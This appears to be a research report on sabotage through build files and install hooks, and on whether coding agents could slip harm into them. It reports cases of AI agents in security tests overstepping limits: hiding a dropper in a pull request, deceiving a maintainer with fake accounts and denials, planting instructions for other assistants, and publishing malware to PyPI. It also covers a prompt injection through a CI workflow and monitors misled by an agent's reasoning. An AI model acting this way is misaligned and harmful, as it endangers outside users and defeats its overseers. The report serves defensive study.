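Building Orion on a clean machine from the source in the repository would have produced a clean copy, because the attack depended on a program running on SolarWinds' server. A clean machine would not have helped with xz-utils, where the tarball itself contained the instructions for inserting the backdoor. An edited build script takes effect wherever someone builds from it, while a compromised build machine affects only what is built on that machine. However, the compromised machine can alter the product even if every input file is sound.

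The SolarWinds attack is good evidence that a product can be unsafe even when its repository has been reviewed and its signature is valid, and that a build can be sabotaged without an error or a warning. It doesn't show whether reviewers overlook harmful edits to build scripts, since no reviewer had such an edit to look at. The attackers were also outsiders who needed months of preparation to control the build server, whereas a coding agent given administrator access to such a server has that control from the start.

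The xz attack is the best example of harm carried by build files, but it is limited evidence about code review. The macro that started the attack was only in the tarball, so its success does not show that reviewers of pull requests would have missed it. The full stop in the Landlock test is better evidence because it went through the repository, but it is only one line in one project.

An attacker could also combine the two routes if a build machine keeps its state from one build to the next. A harmful script could then leave something behind that alters later builds, even after someone has removed the edit from the repository. SUNSPOT survived restarts of SolarWinds' server, so that server did keep its state. But intruders who already had access to the network installed SUNSPOT, and neither case is an example of a build script taking over the machine that ran it.

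## Why do harmful changes to build files escape notice?

The xz and SolarWinds attackers kept most of their work out of pull requests, so neither attack tested code review much. In the projects that researchers have studied, reviewers do look at build files, contrary to the common claim that nobody does. But they comment on them less than on other code, and the files are hard to judge even on a close reading.

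### How often reviewers comment on build files

The main evidence comes from two open-source communities, Qt (a toolkit for C++ programs) and Eclipse (best known for its Java development tools). *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) examined 502,931 changes that these communities had merged by March 2022. Both use a review tool that records which file each comment refers to. The researchers sorted the changed files into build files, tests and production code (the program itself) and counted how many of each drew a comment, ignoring comments by bots and by the change's own author.

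| Files in the change | Build files with a comment | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one kind | 5.87% | 16.61% | 12.52% |
| Build and production | 7.18% | 14.18% | |
| Build and test | 6.59% | | 12.45% |

The published 16.61% is probably too high. The study also reports that 56,775 production files in that group had comments and 436,846 did not, which gives a rate of 11.5%. This lower figure fits the study's other calculations better, including an overall comment rate of 11.79%. By either figure, reviewers commented on build files at most about half as often as on production code.

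That finding is about discussion and doesn't mean the files went unreviewed. Every change in the sample had at least one reviewer because the researchers left out those that had none, so the study can't show how many build changes went in without any reviewer. Changes to build files alone had 2.52 reviewers on average, slightly more than the 2.17 for changes to production code alone. The study also can't show how carefully the reviewers read, since someone who studies a file and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. Some of the silence is surely harmless, because raising a version number rarely needs discussion.

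When reviewers did discuss a change that touched only build files, they wrote about as much as they did about other code. Nejati and colleagues classified 500 comments on build files and found that 29.6% pointed out a defect, compared with about 14% for production code and 9% for tests in earlier studies. Either build changes contain more mistakes or reviewers comment on them only when something is wrong.

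The largest group of comments, 35%, concerned readability, upkeep and documentation. Others dealt with platforms, settings and the location of files. None of the study's 14 types of issue is about security or deliberate harm. This suggests that reviewers of build files mostly look for other problems, though it may only reflect how rare sabotage is.

The researchers chose Qt and Eclipse partly because both review code intensively, so the figures may overstate how well smaller projects, such as xz with its two maintainers, review build files. The study also covers only Maven, QMake and CMake build files, not m4 macros, CI workflows or install hooks.

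### What reviewers say hinders them

The same researchers interviewed nine developers, and eight of them said that reviewing build files matters at least as much as reviewing other code. Eight also said that most developers pay little attention to build systems. Seven mentioned a lack of expertise, seven mentioned the complexity of the files, and six mentioned a lack of good tools.

As a result, a few specialists do much of the reviewing. One Qt build maintainer said that when a team notices a build change, it may add the build maintainers as reviewers and leave the review to them. Smaller changes stay with the people who look after that part of the program. This division of labour is sensible for honest changes, but somebody has to decide whether a change is small before any specialist sees it. Almost any project would have treated the full stop in xz's Landlock test as a small change.

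All nine interviewees mentioned running the build as the way to test a build change. One saw no need for rigorous review, because a serious mistake would break the build, and said, "All I care about is the ability of building my program." The Qt build maintainer was more cautious and called a successful build "an indicator that maybe this is an OK change". Running the build is a reasonable way to catch accidents, but it would have missed the sabotage of both xz and Orion.

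Nine people are a small sample, although their complaints fit the comment counts.

### How projects handle build edits by coding agents

Coding agents edit build files about as often as people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Builds, CI and routine upkeep accounted for 20.7% of them, against 21.2% of comparable human pull requests. A narrower count comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that 2,383 of about 33,580 agent pull requests, or 7%, changed a CI file. (The 3.25% in the paper's abstract is the share of file changes that involved any YAML file, the format in which most CI workflows are written.)

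Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80% of other pull requests. This could mean that reviewers are slightly stricter about CI, but the mix of agents probably explains part of the gap, because OpenAI's Codex had the highest merge rates and changed YAML files least often. For GitHub Copilot and Devin, projects merged CI changes more readily than other changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects. Dependency updates were among the agents' most frequent tasks, and projects generally merged narrow, well-defined changes more readily than those requiring a broad understanding of the program.

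Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, found 387 agent pull requests that changed build files for Maven, Gradle, CMake or Make. Projects had merged 238 of them (61.4%), mostly straight after the automated checks passed and with no edits by a human reviewer. Reviewers often wrote only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Ghammam and Almukhtar interpret this as early trust in the agents. That may be right, but they had no comparison group, and 61.4% is lower than the merge rates Ghaleb found in the same collection.

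Most of the edits were simple, and a scanner for build files found no problems in 824 of the 945 files, before or after the edit. The agents' changes introduced problems in 66 files. The most common problem was a wildcard in place of a dependency's version number, which lets the build fetch the newest version. A malicious new release of that dependency could then enter the build without anyone editing the project's files.

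A change can be merged without anyone reading it, but the studies that count reviews don't separate out build files. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.38% of the 33,596 agent pull requests they analysed. That figure can mislead because some projects record few reviews for anybody. In repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, 28.92% of the agents' and 34.52% of the humans' had no review. By their counts, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of the humans'.

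Humans were the only reviewers for 25.21% of the reviewed pull requests written by people, compared with 8.08% of those written by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that agent and human pull requests are reviewed at similar rates. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones without human review. But when a person did review an agent's work, the only reviewer was most often the person who had started the agent. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but also asked for the change and presumably wants it finished.

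There is therefore still little data on how closely people read an agent's build edits. Much of the data also comes from 2025 pull requests, and both the agents and their users' habits have changed since.

### Why a careful reader can still miss the harm

More reviewers would help, but several features of build files make a harmful edit hard to recognise even when an attentive person reads it.

In many projects, the build runs generated code that differs from the code reviewers read. A reviewer who sees a new line in configure.ac has to work out what shell code the macros will produce from it, what Makefile that code will write, and what make will then do. Pappas and Gazzillo point out that C projects generate build code extensively, and that the extra layers also make automatic analysis harder. The xz attackers didn't have to put a suspicious line in a Makefile that anyone reviewed, because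 their macro caused the Makefile to be rewritten during configuration. Even without generated code, a change to a build file often has effects well beyond the files that were edited, according to *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?*

A reviewer also needs to know several languages. The small image library described earlier contains C, but its build uses m4, shell, make, and perhaps CMake and YAML. Each has its own rules for quoting text and handling errors. In a Makefile, replacing a tab with spaces can change what a line means. A good C programmer may know these languages only well enough to copy an existing line and adjust it. The Linux kernel's build system has over 200,000 lines, and few of the people who review the kernel's C code can know all of it.

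Reviewers usually read a script line by line, but they may only check that a sample image is there and has a sensible name. For a binary file, the review page generally shows only that the file has changed. Yet a build script can read any data file and run what it finds inside, as the xz macro did with a test fixture. Nothing in the fixture itself shows that a script elsewhere will run it. To see the danger, a reviewer has to connect the two files, which may arrive in different commits or, as with xz, in different places.

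Build scripts also legitimately behave differently on different machines. In a sample of 500 comments studied by Nejati and colleagues, 9.2% concerned configuration for particular platforms and another 18% variables and flags that alter the build. A condition in a build file therefore looks normal. But the checks on a pull request usually cover only a few combinations of system and settings. If a harmful instruction runs only when a distribution packages the software, those checks will pass without running it.

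Some projects keep generated files in the repository, such as a configure script or a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. A small edit elsewhere can change thousands of lines in such a file, so GitHub hides changes to files it recognises as generated until the reviewer chooses to open them. This is reasonable, since few people could usefully read that much machine output, but it relies on the file being what the generator produced. A line added by hand would be hidden along with the rest.

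Automated security checks offer little protection against harmful changes to build files. Pappas and Gazzillo write that the usual checkers analyse program code and ignore the build system. A harmful build script can also switch the checkers off, because the build often decides whether they run. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) examines some exceptions, which check the workflows of GitHub's own CI service. But Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *Understanding the Implications of Changes to Build Systems*, describe automated quality checks on build files as rare, so most of the checking is left to human reviewers.

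### Install hooks and CI workflows in recent attacks

In 2026 attackers used install hooks and CI workflows for the same purpose, often with much less preparation than the xz attack needed.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers can install from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 using a stolen publishing token, a credential that lets its holder release new versions. According to The Hacker News, the attacker had added one line to package.json, a postinstall hook that installed an autonomous AI agent called OpenClaw. Cline's maintainers found no other changes. The release was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

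Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the hook did not start OpenClaw's background service. But the hook would have installed any other package the attacker named just as quietly.

This attack was possible because of a CI workflow in Cline's repository. The workflow started Anthropic's model Claude whenever somebody opened an issue, such as a bug report, and gave it broad permission to run commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan had discovered that an outsider could write instructions to the model in the issue's title. An attacker could then use the model to tamper with the cache, the files that CI jobs keep to save time. The nightly release job used the same cache and had access to publishing credentials. The Hacker News reports that the attack happened this way, although nobody has identified the attacker.

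The faulty workflow was added to the repository on 21 December 2025, eight weeks before the malicious release, apparently in good faith to save the maintainers work. A reviewer looking for malicious code would have found none, because the danger was in the permissions and in a cache shared with a more privileged job, which is easy to overlook when reading one workflow file at a time.

In September 2026 an attacker directly edited the release workflow of dforge-mcp, a small npm package, to publish malware that the security firm CloudSEK named GHAPPIER. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The attacker first changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the workflow, and fourteen minutes later rewrote it so that it could publish without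 a person present. The project's normal release system then built and published the malicious version, which remained the latest for about 36 minutes.

The three changed lines contained no malware, and a maintainer might make the same edit to speed up releases. The harmful code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file and ran when a user started the program. The official workflow had built the release from the official repository, so the release's provenance attestation was valid and listed the attacker's commit. CloudSEK said that provenance shows where an artifact was built, "not whether its source was honest".

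The Cline attacker published straight to npm, and the GHAPPIER attacker could push to the main branch without a pull request, so no reviewer had a chance to reject either change. The two attacks are therefore not evidence that reviewers miss such edits, but they do show that a small edit can be enough.

Other attackers have used install hooks to steal credentials. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes an 11 July release whose install hook started a program to collect cloud credentials, browser data and the settings of AI coding tools. On 8 October, a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents in isolation, did much the same. Its hook ran on the developer's machine or CI server, outside Tensorlake's isolation. Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, according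 to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

Eleven minutes is much shorter than the five weeks that the xz backdoor lasted. An install hook is fairly easy to find, because package.json is usually short and security companies scan new releases. But the hook runs as soon as someone installs the package, so it can steal a developer's credentials even if it goes unnoticed for only a few minutes.

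The new default in npm 12 should make these attacks harder, at least against people who have upgraded. Attackers have already begun to adapt. Global Security Mag's *Alerte cybermenaces Checkmarx* describes a package with no install hook, whose harmful code sat in an ordinary library function and ran when a program used it.

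## Have AI agents already put harmful code in install or packaging scripts?

Yes, although the clearest cases come from security tests. In July 2026 an AI agent wrote a malicious setup.py, a Python installation script, and GitHub's servers ran it in at least 53 containers. Another agent in the same test proposed a change containing hidden malware to a real open-source project. The second case is more relevant to code review because the agent submitted the change through a pull request, whereas the people behind the Cline and GHAPPIER attacks published without one.

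### The test and its 19 unsanctioned actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack a cyber range (a simulated company network). Each agent had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two versions of the range. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses of a model. The public can't use the models in this form.

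In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work and does not release to the public, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that these are counts, not rates, but AISI's run totals allow rates to be calculated. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, and in one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

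Even that comparison is shaky, because the runs affected each other. One Mythos 5 agent put a GitHub credential in a public place, and agents in three other runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol's, found it and used it.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

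### A bug fix with malware inside

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, published by the security firm Socket, the Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words from the range's fictional theme. Chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. One of them maintained a program that had no connection with the range, but the agent concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically download the program's next release, and that harmful code in that release would let the agent into the network.

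The agent then opened a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained a dropper, a short piece of code that downloads and runs further malware. The agent had designed the dropper not to run during CI. According to The Hacker News, merging the pull request would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through the release workflow, anyone who downloaded the installers. The agent twice replaced the harmful code with a new version after people objected to it.

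It is less certain that this code was in a build script. Gooding calls one version a post-install dropper, which fetched another script while making the installation appear successful. That suggests installation code, but neither she nor The Hacker News names the file. AISI's researchers later published the agent's notes from before the pull request in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The notes contain a plan to edit the program's main source file. The pull request is therefore good evidence that an agent will hide malware in a change meant for release, but weaker evidence that agents prefer to hide it in build scripts.

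The agent also tried to influence the people deciding whether to accept its change. It used a second account to pose as a user who had read the code and found nothing wrong, then thanked that account from the first one for checking. It sent five file transfers under false names. Two carried malware, and it used the other three to try to persuade the maintainer to merge and release the change. It also hid instructions in a GitHub issue telling other people's coding assistants to download and run a script. Invented correspondents served a similar purpose in the xz-utils campaign, where they pressed Lasse Collin to hand over the project, but that campaign took years and this one took less than two days.

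A GitHub user thought the instructions in the issue looked suspicious and ran the script in an isolated container. The agent briefly gained control of the container and searched it for GitHub credentials, but retrieved none. The user then publicly warned the maintainer about the pull request. In response, the agent denied that the code was malicious, edited its earlier posts, rewrote its branch's history and described the malware as left over from development. The maintainer concluded that the code was malware and closed the pull request.

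Human review worked here, in a project with no special protection. But a stranger's warning helped, and that warning began with the suspicious text in the issue, so the case doesn't show that a maintainer reading only the changed files would have found the dropper. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several of these incidents as narrow. GitHub had also held back the project's CI checks because the account was a first-time contributor. The Hacker News counts this as a control that hindered the agent, although the checks might well have passed, since the dropper was meant to stay inactive in CI.

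### The setup.py that ran on GitHub's servers

The clearest use of a packaging file came from a different Mythos 5 run, the one that leaked the credential. According to The Hacker News, the agent placed a malicious installer in 145 repositories, presumably ones its own account controlled, and used GitHub to send commands to its malware. Some of these repositories contained a harmful setup.py.

GitHub's automated Dependabot service examines a project's dependencies and proposes updates. When it processed these repositories, it ran the agent's setup.py in at least 53 containers, even though nobody had decided to install the package.

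AISI found no sign that the code had escaped from the containers. GitHub's bug bounty programme treats code execution in these jobs as expected behaviour, so GitHub evidently built the service assuming that some projects would be hostile. Gooding reports that GitHub later suspended the account and that the agent appealed while posing as a human.

This case shows that an agent can write a packaging file that runs harmful code on someone else's server. It is not evidence about whether a reviewer would catch such a file, because the agent apparently needed no one's approval to add it.

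### A malicious package on PyPI

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a related case that it had found in its own testing. Mythos 5 was attempting a similar exercise, built by an outside firm, and was told in the prompt that it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the agent used it to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public service from which people install most Python software.

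According to Anthropic, the agent needed an email address to get an account, and a phone number to register the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found another way to register and published three versions of the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's database. The system that leaked them was the company's automated scanner, according to Gooding. PyPI later removed the package.

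This attack got further than the pull request because publishing on PyPI did not require a maintainer's approval. The Hacker News quotes the agent's early reasoning that publishing to the live service would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The agent later convinced itself that the internet it could see was a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026.

Anthropic first described this and two other incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, but it changed its view after a longer investigation. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands, one at a time, and the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that allowed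 it to continue.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the GitHub incident on 23 October 2026. They shared transcripts but did separate analyses, although Kumari calls this a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Anthropic restarted the agent several times from a point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of these replays, so the original attack was not a rare accident. Three other models began it in between 0% and 13% of replays under similar conditions.

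Järviniemi and colleagues started slightly later, when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its earlier work to make room to continue. The researchers removed language from this summary that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets and that the agent was on the public internet. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another program generated fake results for the agent's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

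Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope when given about four of the 16 clarifications, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even when given every clarification. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

A plain prohibition therefore made a large difference. The agents in the July test never had one, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell them specifically to leave outsiders alone. Three failures in 25 is still far too many for a prohibition to be the only safeguard. The result is harder to interpret because, even with all the clarifications, the summary listed the malicious pull request among the next steps, so the agent had to choose between the plan and the warnings in its own notes. The researchers also point out that limits on a task would usually be in the main instructions,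 where a model might give them more weight.

Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 did not continue. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

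These results look worse for the other models than Anthropic's 0% to 13%, probably because the two experiments measured different decisions. Anthropic counted how often a model began the attack. AISI gave models an attack that was already well under way, with fake accounts and a posted issue, and counted even further preparation as continuing. A model may be more willing to continue such an attack than to start one. When models did stop, they typically left the earlier harmful posts in place.

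Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it inferred that an AI agent ran the project because the repository contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. That argument is circular because its premise is that the attack was part of the exercise.

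The researchers call this motivated reasoning, noting that every clearly invalid argument they found supported continuing the attack. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to look absurd. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it attacked, even though its commands mostly turned up evidence against any link with the exercise.

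Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the agent's claims about a simulation were persuasive. But The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub incident immediately.

### How often other models attempt a supply-chain attack

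AISI built a larger test to find out whether the incident was peculiar to one model. The test consists of 100 invented security exercises, each of which gives the agent a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. It runs on Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model simulates the surrounding computers and websites. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards a supply-chain attack on somebody outside the exercise. The last stage was an attempt to deliver a payload (the harmful code itself). AISI also used the test in a separate report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

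| Model | Runs | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
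| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column come from the models' own written reasoning. The researchers treat them as indicative only, but they help explain some of the low rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its long reasoning before the exercise ended, so its true rate could be higher.

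GPT-6 Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation. They also argue that a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance, because Mythos 5 expressed the same belief while attacking a real person.

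The test counted any attempt to deliver harmful code to an outsider, regardless of which file contained it. The results therefore support the claim that several models will try to compromise other people's software to finish a task, but they don't show how often the attempts used build scripts.

### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in both organisations' simulations. Anthropic says it could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it hypothesises that changes in training brought the improvement. It offers some evidence that biased reasoning became less common, on a test kept separate from training, when it added more training exercises aimed at good conduct.

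Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell from these results whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests, so the models' conduct may have improved less than it appears. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and models that did so generally refrained from attacking.

The two explanations are compatible, since Anthropic's training experiment measured biased reasoning, while AISI's doubt is about how often the models attack. Anthropic is also cautious about its simulations. In its recreation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation.

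That 30% is much higher than the 1% or less the same two models reached in AISI's test. Much of the difference probably comes from the scenarios. Anthropic's exercise left the model no legitimate way to succeed, while AISI's at least named a target the model was allowed to attack. A model's rate in one simulation is therefore a poor estimate of how it would behave in another, let alone in real work.

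### An assigned task or a hidden aim

The malicious pull request was sabotage in the ordinary sense, because it would have harmed the program's users while looking like a bug fix. Scheming also requires a hidden aim, but the agents in these incidents were pursuing the aim their testers had given them, by means the testers would have rejected.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the exercise and that deception emerged as a by-product. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt made this more likely. It declared the intended way into the network off limits, so the agent had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs took unsanctioned action even with correct instructions. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents from its own testing.

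The agent in the GitHub case aimed its deception at the maintainer, GitHub and other bystanders, and there is little sign that it was trying to hide from AISI. It used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and that traffic set off AISI's alarm. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. According to Anthropic, the agent in the PyPI case never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done.

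In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A schemer would need this ability to adjust its account to its audience. But the result doesn't show that the model had a long-term aim to protect, and Anthropic describes the model's answers to such questions as generally inconsistent.

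The lack of evidence for a hidden aim is also only partly reassuring, because much of what the investigators know comes from the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either. They think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning was aimed at completing its task, but say this is difficult to analyse.

The agents were also positioned differently from a company's coding agent. The one that submitted the pull request was an outsider to the project and had to persuade a maintainer who had never heard of it to accept its code. Neither that agent nor the one that published on PyPI changed software that AISI or Anthropic was building for its own use.

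## What changes when the possible saboteur is your own coding agent?

The agents in the July 2026 incidents attacked software that belonged to strangers. A company's own coding agent starts in a stronger position because the company gives it an account, a copy of the code and a reason to change it. The people behind the xz and SolarWinds attacks worked for many months to reach that position.

### Three attackers compared

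| | xz contributor | SolarWinds intruders | In-house coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | None, though anyone could send patches | None, so they broke in | Whatever the organisation grants, usually the repository and a command line |
| Time needed to gain trust | About 14 months until Jia Tan merged changes alone, and 14 more until the first backdoored release | No trust needed, but at least nine months from break-in to trial build | None |
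| What the logs contain | Every commit and mailing-list message, but not the making of the tarball | No trace in the repository; the file swaps happened only on the build server | Potentially every command, edit and line of written reasoning |
| Who reviews the work | Lasse Collin at first; later, Jia Tan could merge without a reviewer | Nobody, because they proposed no change | Staff, another AI system, both or neither, depending on the organisation's rules |
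| Can the attacker touch the build machine? | Only through scripts in the tarball, which distributions ran | Yes, they could run their own program on it | Through any script that CI runs, and directly if the agent has access to the server |

The 14-month figure is partly an inference. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) found that Jia Tan first merged a commit alone in December 2022, and they assumed that Jia Tan had received permission to do so by then.

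Most entries in the last column are the organisation's own choices. It decides what the agent can access, what to record and who reads the records, whereas SolarWinds did not choose to let intruders onto its build server. Making a new agent earn its permissions over several months would give little evidence that it is trustworthy, because a saboteur could behave well for that long, as Jia Tan did by sending mostly sound patches for two years.

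### What carries over from the earlier attacks

Jia Tan needed an excuse for each preparatory change. The backdoor relied on the ifunc feature, for example, which a contributor with no other known history had to propose first. A coding agent rarely needs to invent an excuse, because its operator asks it to repair builds, update dependencies and support new systems. An alarm on every build edit would therefore mostly flag ordinary work.

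Many projects run CI on a pull request as soon as someone opens it, using the pull request's version of the build scripts. A harmful script may therefore run on the CI server, with any credentials available to the job, before a reviewer reads it. Rejecting the pull request keeps the change out of the product but does not undo what the script did on the server. In AISI's test, GitHub held back the CI checks on the malicious pull request because the account was new to the project. An in-house agent that has contributed before would not normally have its checks held back for that reason.

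Build files also determine which checks run. Jia Tan exploited this in 2023 against Google's crash-testing service, OSS-Fuzz. Jia Tan became xz's main contact there, a change that Collin approved by hand, and some months later asked OSS-Fuzz to disable ifunc in its test builds of xz. Lins and colleagues report that a bot labelled this request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact with a history in the project. The request was quickly approved. A Google security engineer later explained that developers can choose which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

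That policy is reasonable for honest maintainers, who know their own software best. But it also let the person whose code was being tested decide how much of it to test. The same is true in an organisation whose agent can edit the workflow that checks the agent's code.

The agent can misuse this power without scheming. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around a technical obstacle. A security scanner that keeps failing is such an obstacle, and deleting it from the workflow is a quick way to make the build pass.

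An agent that prepares releases could also make the released files differ from the source in the repository, which the xz attack depended on. GitHub automatically generates source archives for each tagged release, but projects can upload others. Version 5.6.0 of xz had four uploaded source archives, which contained the altered macro. The developer had signed these archives, while GitHub's automatic ones are unsigned, so packagers who wanted signed source had a reason to choose the compromised files.

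The gap between repository and tarball remained common after the attack. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only 10 started directly from the automatic archive. They could not identify the exact origin of the code for nine, and the rest used uploaded tarballs or a separate distribution channel. This preliminary 2024 count suggests that packagers could not have treated a difference between repository and tarball as a warning sign.

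One of their proposals is to build these tarballs in CI instead of on a developer's computer, so that code in the repository, which anyone can audit, determines the contents. With a coding agent, this helps only if the agent cannot change that code on its own. The GHAPPIER attacker rewrote a release workflow in the official repository, and the project's normal system then published the malware.

### What an operator can do that the earlier victims could not

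Nobody recorded how Jia Tan made the 5.6.0 tarball, so investigators had to work backwards from its contents. An organisation can record everything its own agent does and search the records again when it learns what to look for. After its models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

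A search for internet access could miss a script that changes a compiler option, since such a script need not connect to anything. Claude's role as the reviewer also matters, because in a control setting an organisation cannot simply assume that one copy of a model will report what another has done.

Records also have to be read in time to be useful. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, objects that Anthropic noticed three of these break-ins only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The commentary also points to a disclosure that some agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The word "potentially" in the table's last column is therefore important, because a company that can record and monitor its agents may still fail to do so for some of them.

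An operator can also narrow an agent's permissions, for example by withholding the publishing token or letting the agent edit C files but not CI workflows. Jia Tan's victims could not do this, because they had no say over which permissions the xz project gave its maintainers. Many of the remedies Lins and colleagues discuss for open-source projects, such as proof of identity, better pay for maintainers and the threat of prosecution, address the contributor's identity and motives. These offer little protection against an agent, because the operator already knows which model it is using, and the model is not paid and cannot be prosecuted.

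Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, though. An agent that is not allowed to edit build files cannot repair a broken build. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, but it used the model so widely that it could not rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the kinds of harm it considered.

Rejecting an agent's work is easier than rejecting a volunteer's. Collin was an unpaid maintainer under pressure to accept help, and if he openly doubted Jia Tan, he risked losing the only person offering much of it. When the 5.4.5 tarball looked odd, he had to keep asking for an explanation and never got one. An organisation can discard an agent's edit without giving a reason, then ask for a simpler version or have an employee write the change, losing mainly the reviewer's time.

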